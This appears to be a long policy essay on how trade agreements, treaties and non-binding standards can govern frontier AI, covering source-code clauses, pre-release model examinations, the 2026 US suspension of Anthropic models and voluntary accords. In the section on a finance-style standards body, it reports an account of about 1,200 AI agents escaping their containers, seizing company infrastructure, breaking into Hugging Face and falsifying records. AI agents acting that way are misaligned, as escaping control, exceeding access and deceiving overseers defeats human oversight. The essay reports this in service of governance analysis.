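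As a second choice, Jones and colleagues recommend an exclusion on this model, so that governments need not keep updating the exceptions. They would prefer to drop the source-code clause and rely on trade secrets law, which already forbids unfair commercial use of confidential information. New Zealand stopped negotiating source-code clauses after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the CPTPP's exceptions and exclusions did not protect Māori interests well enough from its digital rules. Those exclusions included one that New Zealand puts in all its trade agreements to safeguard its duties to Māori. Even a country with a broad exclusion of its own may therefore be safer without a source-code clause.

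The third technique is a schedule of exempt sectors, which trade lawyers often call "Annex II". Many trade and investment treaties open all service sectors to foreign companies except those a party lists. Annex I usually lists existing measures that a party wants to keep, and Annex II lists sectors in which it "reserves the right to adopt or maintain any measure", including measures stricter than its current ones. Several CPTPP governments use Annex II for social services such as public education and health care. Lawyers call the entries reservations, but the Vienna Convention's limits on reservations do not apply because the other parties negotiate and accept the entries as part of the treaty.

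An entry protects only the state that lists it, so that state has to make its own concessions in the negotiations to get it. It also overrides only certain obligations. In the CPTPP, entries can override the digital rules on data flows, the location of computers and discrimination against foreign digital products, but Article 14.2 does not extend that effect to the source-code article. A state that listed AI in its CPTPP schedule could therefore favour local developers but still could not demand a foreign developer's source code.

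Some state may already have listed AI in one of the many schedules now in force, but AI is hard to list because schedules divide the economy into sectors, and one model may draft contracts, read X-rays and write software. An entry for "AI services" might not cover a bank that uses a model to approve loans, while an entry for every use of AI would exempt much of the economy. States also need to be consistent across their trade agreements. Under the American deal with Bangladesh, a Bangladeshi reservation overrides the ban on discriminating against US services only if all of Bangladesh's trade agreements permit the measure.

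### Examining every frontier model before release

Suppose a country bars developers by law from releasing a frontier model there until the national regulator has examined the model and its code. Domestic and foreign developers face the same examination, and inspectors may not copy or share what they see.

The regulator has good reasons to ask for the code. Jones and colleagues explain that auditors can assess a system more thoroughly when they see more of it, including its weights, its code and the developer's own test results. Audits that rely only on questioning the model are less rigorous, and a weak audit can do harm by making people trust the system. And if the regulator waits for a complaint, it will see the code only after the damage is done.

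#### Where access needs a specific investigation

Under the USMCA or one of the American bilateral deals, the law clearly falls within the ban because it makes access to code a condition of selling the model. The regulator therefore has to rely on the exception for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding".

The regulator can reasonably argue that inspections and examinations should mean something more than the pursuit of a suspected offence, since the list includes them alongside investigations. It can also argue that each review is specific because it concerns one named model. The company would reply that a demand made for every model is not specific, and that the regulator's reading would let any government demand everyone's code by calling each demand an examination.

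The company would probably win. CCIA, which represents the industry, describes the bilateral clauses as preventing regulators from "using licensing, certification, or market entry requirements to compel disclosure". Rahimian Bajgiran, who wants Canada to get an exclusion for preventive audits, reads the USMCA the same way.

Leaving out the word "specific" might change the result. The UK–Ukraine agreement allows access "in furtherance of an investigation, inspection, examination" or similar process, and Jones and colleagues think this covers checks before release. Kushe reads the similar list in the EU–India agreement as requiring Indian officials to wait until a case is under way. When experts read such similar lists differently, a cautious ministry will probably not risk the law.

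The exception also covers only examinations by a "regulatory body or judicial authority", but in Britain the most experienced testers of frontier models work for the AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator. A law that sent models to such an institute, or to a private laboratory, could fall outside the exception even where the treaty allowed examinations. Jones and colleagues would solve this by protecting any check carried out "by or on behalf of" a regulator.

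Malaysia has slightly more room. Its deal lets it require access to software used for critical infrastructure, but only to the extent needed to keep the infrastructure working properly. It could probably examine a model that controls a power grid before the operator switched it on, but not a chatbot that helps people make weapons.

#### Where a general public-policy exception applies

Most trade agreements also have general exceptions, usually copied from Article XIV of the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a 1994 treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The article excuses measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" or to maintain public order, as long as the government does not use them to discriminate unfairly or as a disguised restriction on trade.

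The law's purpose would qualify if, for example, the regulator feared that a model could help amateurs make a biological weapon. It would be harder to show that the law is necessary. The company would argue that the regulator could learn enough by questioning the model, without seeing any code. The regulator would answer with research showing that such tests miss things, but it would still have to explain why it needs the code of every frontier model, including those with no sign of danger. Jones and colleagues cite trade lawyers who advise regulators to demand code only in exceptional, high-risk cases.

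This defence could succeed, especially if the law required access to code only after cheaper tests had left doubts. But the regulator has to prove a danger before carrying out the examination meant to discover it. It also has to do so again in each dispute, since a ruling on one model would not settle what was necessary for the next.

Article 207 of the EU–UK agreement confirms that the general exceptions apply to certification procedures, so the British or EU version of this law could rely on them. The regulator could also use the special exception for public safety "with regard to users online", which has no necessity test but requires safeguards against disclosure. That exception would suit a law about what a chatbot tells its users, but it would be a poor fit if the regulator worried that the model might escape its developer's control, because the people at risk would not be users.

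#### Where the agreement has a broad exclusion

The agreement could say that each party may adopt measures it deems appropriate to ensure the safety of AI systems, and that nothing in the agreement affects those measures. The regulator would then have very little to prove. The phrase "it deems appropriate" leaves the choice of method to the government, so a tribunal would not ask whether questioning the model would have been enough.

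The company's government could still argue that the law had nothing to do with safety. That argument would be weak against this law, but strong if inspectors had to give the code to a state-owned developer. The words "it deems appropriate" let a government judge whether a measure is suitable, but do not clearly let it decide what counts as a safety measure. Drafters who want a tribunal to decide that should say so.

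The exclusion also has to cover the whole agreement, not only the source-code clause. Most of the American bilateral deals require partners to admit US goods that meet US or international standards without further conformity assessment. This requirement would not obviously affect a chatbot, which is a service, but it could stop a government from testing an American robot or medical device that runs on AI.

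### Trade secrets and disguised protectionism

Trade negotiators object to broad exclusions because they fear that governments will use safety as a pretext for obtaining foreign technology or keeping foreign products out. In comments to the US trade representative, CCIA called forced disclosure of code and weights "threats to the cross-border supply of AI services". Another trade group named China in the same set of comments, according to The Express Tribune's *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026). The article also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in a letter for the secrecy provisions to be removed from the USMCA. CCIA (2025) maintains that the agreement's digital rules have proved "remarkably durable and sufficiently flexible", so regulators do not need more room to regulate.

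On trade secrets, Jones and colleagues reply that the governments that force companies to disclose source code have not signed treaties with source-code clauses, so the clauses mainly restrain governments that were not forcing disclosure. Companies also usually cannot enforce the clauses themselves, but they can sue under trade secrets law. The first point would be much weaker if China, which applied to join the CPTPP in 2021, became a member and was bound by its clause. A company may also doubt that it would get a fair hearing in the courts of the country that took its code.

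Companies also have a safety argument against handing over model weights. If thirty regulators each held a copy of a frontier model's weights, thieves would have thirty more places to steal them from. Drafters can address this by having inspectors read the code on the developer's premises without taking it away. Several existing clauses require safeguards against unauthorised disclosure, and a broad exclusion could keep that requirement as its only condition.

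Protectionism is harder to rule out. The usual test is whether a government treats foreign and domestic products alike, but most countries have no frontier developer. Their rules for frontier models burden only foreign companies, even when the motive is honest. A government that wanted to protect a smaller local company could also set its threshold just above that company's largest model. Equal treatment is therefore weak evidence of good faith. Better evidence would be whether the government has explained the risk and accepts reliable examinations done elsewhere. Rasser wants his proposed American review agency to work toward mutual recognition of examinations with allies. Developers could then go through one examination instead of dozens, although each government would depend on the others' competence.

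Negotiators also accept broad exclusions when their own governments want them. Eight of the ten American deals let a party impose tariffs to protect its economic or national security, or for "other similar reasons". That wording is at least as open to abuse as an exclusion for AI safety. The United States has also begun to control frontier models at home. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's unpublished framework for developers "voluntary" in name only.

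Better drafting may matter less in those bilateral deals than in other treaties, because no neutral tribunal applies the exceptions. The deals' enforcement articles provide for consultations, after which the complaining government may act under its own law. Bangladesh's deal, for example, lets the United States restore its former tariff rate. In practice, a small partner can therefore keep an examination law only as long as the United States tolerates it.

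### When the safety measure cuts off supply

An exclusion for safety measures can apply to countries that supply AI as well as those that import it. If an agreement promises a partner access to AI models or advanced chips, the exclusion would let the supplier cut off that access. The American order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 shows how suddenly access can end.

The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic responded that the reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had revealed only minor, already known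 software flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access as well because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) describes them as major American companies and government agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Mythos 5 returned only for approved US government organisations and participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) adds that the department kept the power to withdraw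 access again.

The order's legal basis is also unsettled. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis cited by Rasser, it is doubtful that anything is exported when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, because the software never leaves the country. Allies were more worried about the precedent. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament quoted in Tom's Hardware, said that the United States held a real "kill-switch" over essential technologies.

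Suppose a treaty had promised France access to American models, with an exclusion for "AI safety measures". The United States could argue that the exclusion covered the order because a model with faulty safeguards is unsafe. France could answer that the order was based on nationality, even though an American criminal could exploit the same fault. The United States might reply that its police can reach criminals at home but not abroad, which is a fair reason for treating the two differently. Without knowing what concern had prompted the order, France could not tell whether it was a safety measure, a security measure or pressure on an ally.

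Security measures would probably fall outside the treaty anyway, because most trade agreements have a separate security exception. Governments have long argued that each state judges for itself when that exception applies, and WTO panels have ruled on this claim. A partner would want the treaty to limit both the exclusion and the security exception. The treaty could require the supplier to state the risk in writing, apply the measure to its own users or explain why not, and let a suspension lapse after, say, fourteen days if it gave no reasons. With such a limit, the June order would have expired on 26 June, the day the Commerce Department began to ease it. Anthropic asked for a similar process in domestic law, one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

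This protection is more urgent for models than for chips. Chips that a partner has already received keep working after an export ban, so a sudden ban mainly threatens future deliveries. But a model that runs on the developer's computers can stop working within hours, along with the hospital systems and factories that depend on it.

Many countries, including Britain, want to be free to block models and also want protection from being cut off from them. In October 2026 The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported that the US government had asked developers not to give Britain's institute unreleased models for testing, and had then withdrawn the request. Britain's right to examine models would have been of little use if the US had forbidden developers to cooperate. A single exclusion for "safety measures" would protect both Britain's right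 to examine models and a US ban on sharing them with Britain.

Drafters can write a broad exclusion for measures that decide which models may enter a country's own market and a narrower exception for measures that withhold a promised supply. A country that blocks a model also loses the use of it, so it has some reason not to block models needlessly. When a country withholds a promised supply, much of the harm falls on its partner, which justifies requiring the country to give reasons and notice and to set a time limit.

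The United States has shown little sign of accepting such limits. G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners" in June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in November, deals with supply chains, infrastructure and working groups, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The article mentions no promise of access to models.

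## The case for non-binding standards

Treaty provisions such as protocols, annexes, triggers and exclusions help little if the leading AI powers refuse to sign a treaty. Chatham House, a British research institute, considers enforceable agreements "politically untenable" for both the United States and China at present. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it gains little from an international limit on them. China will not let outsiders see confidential model weights and training processes. Some critics of AI treaties would therefore have no international limits, while others want governments to adopt demanding standards without a treaty.

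### Why treaties might fail

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that governments could not agree on what to require. People within a single country already disagree about what an "aligned" or "safe" model is, and states with different political values would disagree much more. In the United States, limits on what models can do might also limit speech, which the First Amendment protects.

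Governments would also have to check that others were complying. This is easier with a nuclear treaty, which has a clear goal and covers weapons that need scarce materials and equipment that are hard to move. To check an AI model, a foreign government would probably need deep access to the model, its data and the developer's code. McBride and Thierer think no one would grant a competitor this access, and they point out that companies refused early access even to the first AI safety institutes.

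McBride and Thierer object to binding AI treaties mainly because they expect states to cheat when a treaty threatens their security or prosperity. They argue that the United States would obey and its companies would slow down, while its rivals used the time to catch up. They therefore think it wise for governments to discuss AI safety but "foolish" for the United States to accept binding constraints, and they would rely on American leadership in AI instead.

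They wrote this in January 2025, and some of it now looks outdated. They considered it unlikely that AI would create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, but in September 2026 six leading American companies signed a text on monitoring their models for biological and chemical dangers. Developers have also begun to let Britain's AI Security Institute test unreleased models, although this shows only that they trust an ally. Definitions are less of a problem when a rule is narrow, since governments that disagree about fairness can still agree that a model should not break into other people's computers. The point about inspecting a rival has held up better, and Chatham House makes the same point about China.

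### A standards body modelled on finance

Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, also sees little hope of a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing for now, but he thinks the danger is too great to wait. He recounts that in the spring of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from their digital containers and took over part of the company's infrastructure. They then broke into Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models, and falsified the records of what they had done.

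Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a new international organisation that would write safety standards for its members to put into their own laws. It would certify the countries that did so and publicly list those that did not. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already suggested certifying jurisdictions, and possibly requiring certified ones to restrict trade with uncertified ones.

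Trager's closest model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators work, and it puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Its members must apply extra checks to transactions with blacklisted countries. A bank that handles a high-risk client badly can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars, so many banks stop doing business in those countries. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

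Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, also prefers this model to arms control. She argued in Fortune (2026) that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities and verifiable tests, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world.

FATF can change its rules quickly because its members only have to agree on a new text. It adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, whereas the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure takes about a year. Governments still have to write a new FATF standard into national law, so companies feel its effects later. But this step also addresses the complaint that a treaty body can bind a country without its parliament's consent, because a parliament can reject a FATF standard and accept the consequences.

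Suppose the AI body required every member to make developers report serious incidents within three days. Anyone could read a country's laws to check whether it had adopted the rule. If it had not, members could refuse AI products whose supply chains ran through it. They could also stop selling it what it needs to build AI. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print circuits on chips, Germany optical equipment, and South Korea memory chips. Countries that complied would get better access to advanced models, computing power and trade agreements.

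A country can pass such a law without enforcing it. According to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of Trager's article, he would address this through the companies that rent out computing power, which could analyse activity on their systems and report violations, as banks do under FATF's standards. If every member imposed the same duty, these companies would not have to fear losing customers to less watchful competitors.

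Trager cites FATF and the international bodies for aviation and shipping, but the latter two rest on treaties, so only FATF shows that such a system can work without one. The comparison with FATF is weaker than it looks, because much of its power comes from the dollar, which the United States controls. The United States and China hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, so the countries that an AI body would most need to influence are also the hardest to punish. If European governments threatened to withhold chipmaking equipment from the United States, Washington could threaten to cut off its models, as it did to foreigners in June 2026.

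Trager would give both countries permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, without exempting them from the rules. This arrangement would make it easier for them to join, but it would also let either one block a new standard. FATF moved fast in 2001 because the United States had just been attacked and wanted the new rules. An AI body might move just as fast after an incident that frightened both countries, but it might hardly move when a rule would hurt one of them.

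He would start without them if necessary. American and Chinese companies would still have to follow the standards to keep access to markets and supplies in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. This is plausible for companies that sell abroad, if enough of those governments act together. They would still need exclusions in their trade agreements that let them refuse a listed country's products.

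### Two non-binding texts of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security both leave the detailed rules for later. The Accord shows how quickly non-binding promises can become more specific, but it involves only one government, so it does not show whether rival states would cooperate.

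| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Main commitment | Internal controls on frontier models, checked by an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | A common framework for evaluating frontier models, and compliance with national safety standards |
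| Source of later rules | Regular meetings of the companies, and possibly legislation | Common technical standards, and national authorities |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Penalty for breach | None | None |

#### The White House Accord

The central sentence of the one-page Accord reads "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, argues that government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The critic finds the firmer "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards.

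The Accord commits each company to the controls whether or not the law requires them, according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But it has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports, so each company can choose its own.

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Some executives at the White House meeting did not sign, including the chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, according to Hindustan Times'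 *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The follow-up was fast. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported. On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the task force met the companies and the White House published dates, which appear in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

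- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, an independent committee of each board "will aim to" meet and review compliance with the Accord.

These dates address part of the criticism, because on 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. They leave open what the auditor should look for. Each company sets its own minimum standards, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different standards, some of them very low. An auditor could then truthfully report that a weak control was working as intended.

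#### The Paris Call

The signatories of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) want evaluation methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository of testing tools. The text cites the earlier Call for Control of Frontier AI Models as part of its groundwork.

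The strongest promise in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) is "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise. The promise covers future rules without amendment, so it would include a new test that a national authority adopted in 2028. But it adds nothing in a country that has set no standards, and where standards are already law, companies have to follow them anyway.

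Developers also promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, but they will support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories recognised the value of sharing information about incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". That commits them to less than the reporting duty a framework convention could contain from the start.

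Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA considers the Paris Call to lack enforcement power, and noted that it has no shared risk limits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies as signatories on 10 November, including the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch government's list omits Sakana but adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain.

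President Macron's proposal to make market access depend on accepting the Call's principles would work much like Trager's import rules. Signatories would also have to turn those broad principles into requirements that a customs officer or regulator could check.

#### Whether voluntary rules become law

Defenders of voluntary texts can accept most of this criticism and reply that a treaty would not have produced anything by now. The Council of Europe spent about five years on its AI convention, which is still not in force, and Goldberg notes that talks on a treaty about autonomous weapons have just had another setback. The Accord had deadlines after about two months. It also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. A legislature could start with controls that companies already use and auditors who already know where those controls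 fail. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer who criticised the Accord to the news agency AFP, conceded that companies cannot simply ignore a voluntary code when calls for regulation are growing.

American experience gives little reason to expect non-binding standards to become law by themselves. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023. Three years later the companies signed another voluntary text, which the former CFIUS negotiator finds less detailed than the first. A voluntary code can also delay a law if politicians treat it as proof that companies are already dealing with the problem. FATF's standards did become law in many countries, but governments there faced consequences if they failed to act.

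### Whether rivals would follow a costly rule

Companies will often follow an easy rule voluntarily. An incident report takes little work, and a company with nothing to hide gains some trust by filing one. But a rule that delays a model for six months, or forbids a training run, gives an advantage to any competitor that ignores it. Supporters of treaties and of voluntary standards disagree most about this second kind of rule.

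In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman makes the treaty camp's point well. She argues that the two powers do not need to trust each other, but that restraint is rational only if each is confident that the other is constrained too. She therefore calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* applies the same reasoning to a conditional slowdown and casts doubt on whether it would work, because Washington would not accept a freeze that it could not confirm Beijing was honouring, and Beijing would not pause while American companies held a lead.

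McBride and Thierer would agree that rivals will not follow a burdensome rule, but they expect the same of binding rules. They mention that China declined to sign even a non-binding blueprint on military AI. That example also counts against voluntary standards, and it helps explain why they favor staying ahead of rivals.

The United States may be able to adopt some burdensome safety rules without waiting for an agreement with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, their Chinese competitors would also wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink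 the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If these estimates are right, McBride and Thierer exaggerate how much the United States would lose by restraining its own companies.

But American restraint would not make a dangerous Chinese model safer or reassure Beijing about secret American projects. Trager accepts that his standards body could not stop a secret state programme without chip tracking and on-site inspections. He hopes a register of computing power and the habit of reporting would prepare governments for those measures and for a later treaty organisation. MIRI does not want to wait, so its draft treaty starts with inspections and a cap on training.

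## Can treaty rules change as fast as AI?

Supporters of non-binding standards argue that treaties are too slow for AI. The history of older treaties partly supports this, but the speed of rule changes varies widely. States tightened one treaty rule in fourteen months, but have discussed another for more than twelve years without writing it.

The table measures the time from the formal proposal, or the decision to start talks, to the day the rule took legal effect. The last column shows the factor by which a treaty's cap on training computation would loosen during each delay if the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year.

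| Rule | Count starts | Legal effect | Time taken | Cap loosens by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier phase-out of HCFCs (Montreal Protocol adjustment) | March 2007 | May 2008 | 1 year 2 months | 4 |
| Novichok agents added to the chemical weapons lists | October 2018 | June 2020 | 1 year 8 months | 6 |
| Landmine ban (separate treaty) | October 1996 | March 1999 | 2 years 5 months | 14 |
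| Ship and port security code (SOLAS) | November 2001 | July 2004 | 2 years 7 months | 18 |
| Changes to the International Health Regulations | January 2022 | September 2025 | 3 years 8 months | 55 |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985 | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months | 60 |
| Protocol on explosive remnants of war | December 2002 | November 2006 | 3 years 11 months | 75 |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | November 2016 | 4 years 11 months | 200 |
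| Limits on HFCs (Montreal Protocol amendment) | 2009 | January 2019 | Over 9 years | 20,000 or more |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | February 2005 | 9 years 10 months | 50,000 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | Not in force | 5 years so far | 240 so far |
| Autonomous weapons | May 2014 | No rule yet | Over 12 years so far | 500,000 or more so far |

These figures make treaties look faster than they are, because they leave out the years before a formal proposal. In 1974, eleven years before talks on the Montreal Protocol began, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in fridges and spray cans, could destroy ozone.

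### Waiting for ratification

The ozone and climate protocols each took about two and a half years to negotiate. When states adopted the ozone convention in Vienna in 1985, they could not agree on limits, so they asked the UN's environment programme to organise talks on a protocol. They adopted the Montreal Protocol thirty months later. The parties to the 1992 climate convention opened talks on binding targets in April 1995 and adopted the Kyoto Protocol thirty-two months later.

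The Montreal Protocol took effect within sixteen months of its adoption, while Kyoto took more than seven years. Both needed ratification by states that accounted for a large share of the relevant consumption or emissions. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, wanted the ozone limits and ratified the Montreal Protocol early. But it rejected Kyoto in 2001, and that treaty then could not take effect until Russia ratified it in late 2004.

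The Paris Agreement of 2015 had a similar condition and met it in under eleven months. It lets each government choose its own climate target and does not legally require anyone to reach it, so governments risked much less by ratifying. An AI protocol that had to wait for states with half of the world's computing power would need the United States or China to ratify. It would probably take about as long as Kyoto if it imposed a cap, and might move as quickly as Paris if it asked only for national safety plans.

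### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

In 2014, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They held informal expert meetings for three years, then set up a formal expert group (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2023 they told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group met for only ten days in 2026 (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*).

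By autumn 2026 most governments wanted to go further. More than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate a binding agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 for the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

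The CCW's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November, had two main proposals before it. Seven countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the question, proposed fifteen negotiating days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text weakened. A clear majority had backed talks on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed the central point, telling reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop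 international ‘killer robots’ pact*).

On Friday night the majority made several concessions. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

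The conference therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The experts will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to News's *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group drafted only the elements of an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" but recalled that Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

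Under the CCW's consensus practice, any of its 128 parties can block a decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), but they could not adopt anything Russia rejected. These countries could also have rejected the weak text. At the COP31 climate summit, also in November 2026, the EU, Britain, Canada and Norway were among those that rejected a diluted final agreement, and the summit ended without an agreement, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria: Failure of COP31 to Reach Agreement Threatens Global Health*.

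Consensus does not always cause such delays. The CCW's parties adopted their protocol on explosive remnants of war by consensus in 2003, less than a year after agreeing to negotiate. That protocol mainly deals with clearing unexploded shells and bombs after a war, and no major power expected to lose a military advantage because of it. But Russia and the United States are developing autonomous weapons and want to do so without restrictions.

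If the talks produce a binding protocol in November 2028, states will still have to ratify it. The CCW's protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war each took about three years to enter into force after adoption. At that pace, the first rules on autonomous weapons would apply in the second half of 2031, seventeen years after the talks began.

Some observers want willing states to negotiate a separate treaty, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines. When the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a ban in 1996, Canada invited the governments that wanted one to write their own treaty, which took effect within two and a half years. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia. An AI treaty written this way could be just as quick,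 but without the United States and China it would cover few frontier developers.

### Faster changes through annexes

The quickest change in the table concerned HCFCs, the less ozone-damaging chemicals that industry first used to replace CFCs. In March 2007, several governments proposed phasing out HCFCs earlier, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that September. Developing countries had to stop using them by 2030, ten years sooner than planned. Because HCFCs were already on the protocol's lists, the parties could use an adjustment, which no parliament had to ratify.

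The parties took far longer over HFCs, the next generation of replacements, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. HFCs were not on the lists, so limiting them required an amendment. Some governments first proposed one in 2009, but others, including India, resisted formal talks for years, and the parties adopted it only in 2016. It did not take effect until 2019, even though it needed only twenty ratifications instead of the usual two-thirds of the parties. The HFC rule took more than nine years in all, while the rule on the older chemicals took fourteen months, largely because the treaty already covered those chemicals.

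Countries can also add to the chemical weapons lists fairly quickly. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. Russia, which denied involvement in the attack, made its own proposal. The parties adopted both in November 2019, and the additions took effect in June 2020.

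This was the first change to the lists since the convention took effect in 1997. Yet a Soviet chemist had publicly revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, before the convention opened for signature. The procedure took twenty months once governments used it, but they used it only after an attack.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 also prompted the shipping rule. Two months later, the International Maritime Organization ordered a review of security at sea. States adopted a new code for ships and ports in December 2002, and it became binding in July 2004 through tacit acceptance. Most of the time in between was notice, which governments and ports needed to write security plans and train staff. An AI testing rule would need some notice for the same reason.

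The World Health Organization (WHO) also uses tacit acceptance for the International Health Regulations, its rules on outbreaks. In 2022 WHO's members cut the time before future changes take effect from twenty-four months to twelve, and the time for rejecting them from eighteen months to ten. In 2024 they adopted a large package of changes, which eleven states rejected. Seven of them, including Germany and Canada, said they needed parliamentary approval first, and most of these seven may accept the changes later. If a deadline is too short for parliaments to approve a change, a treaty's parties can end up bound by different rules.

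### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

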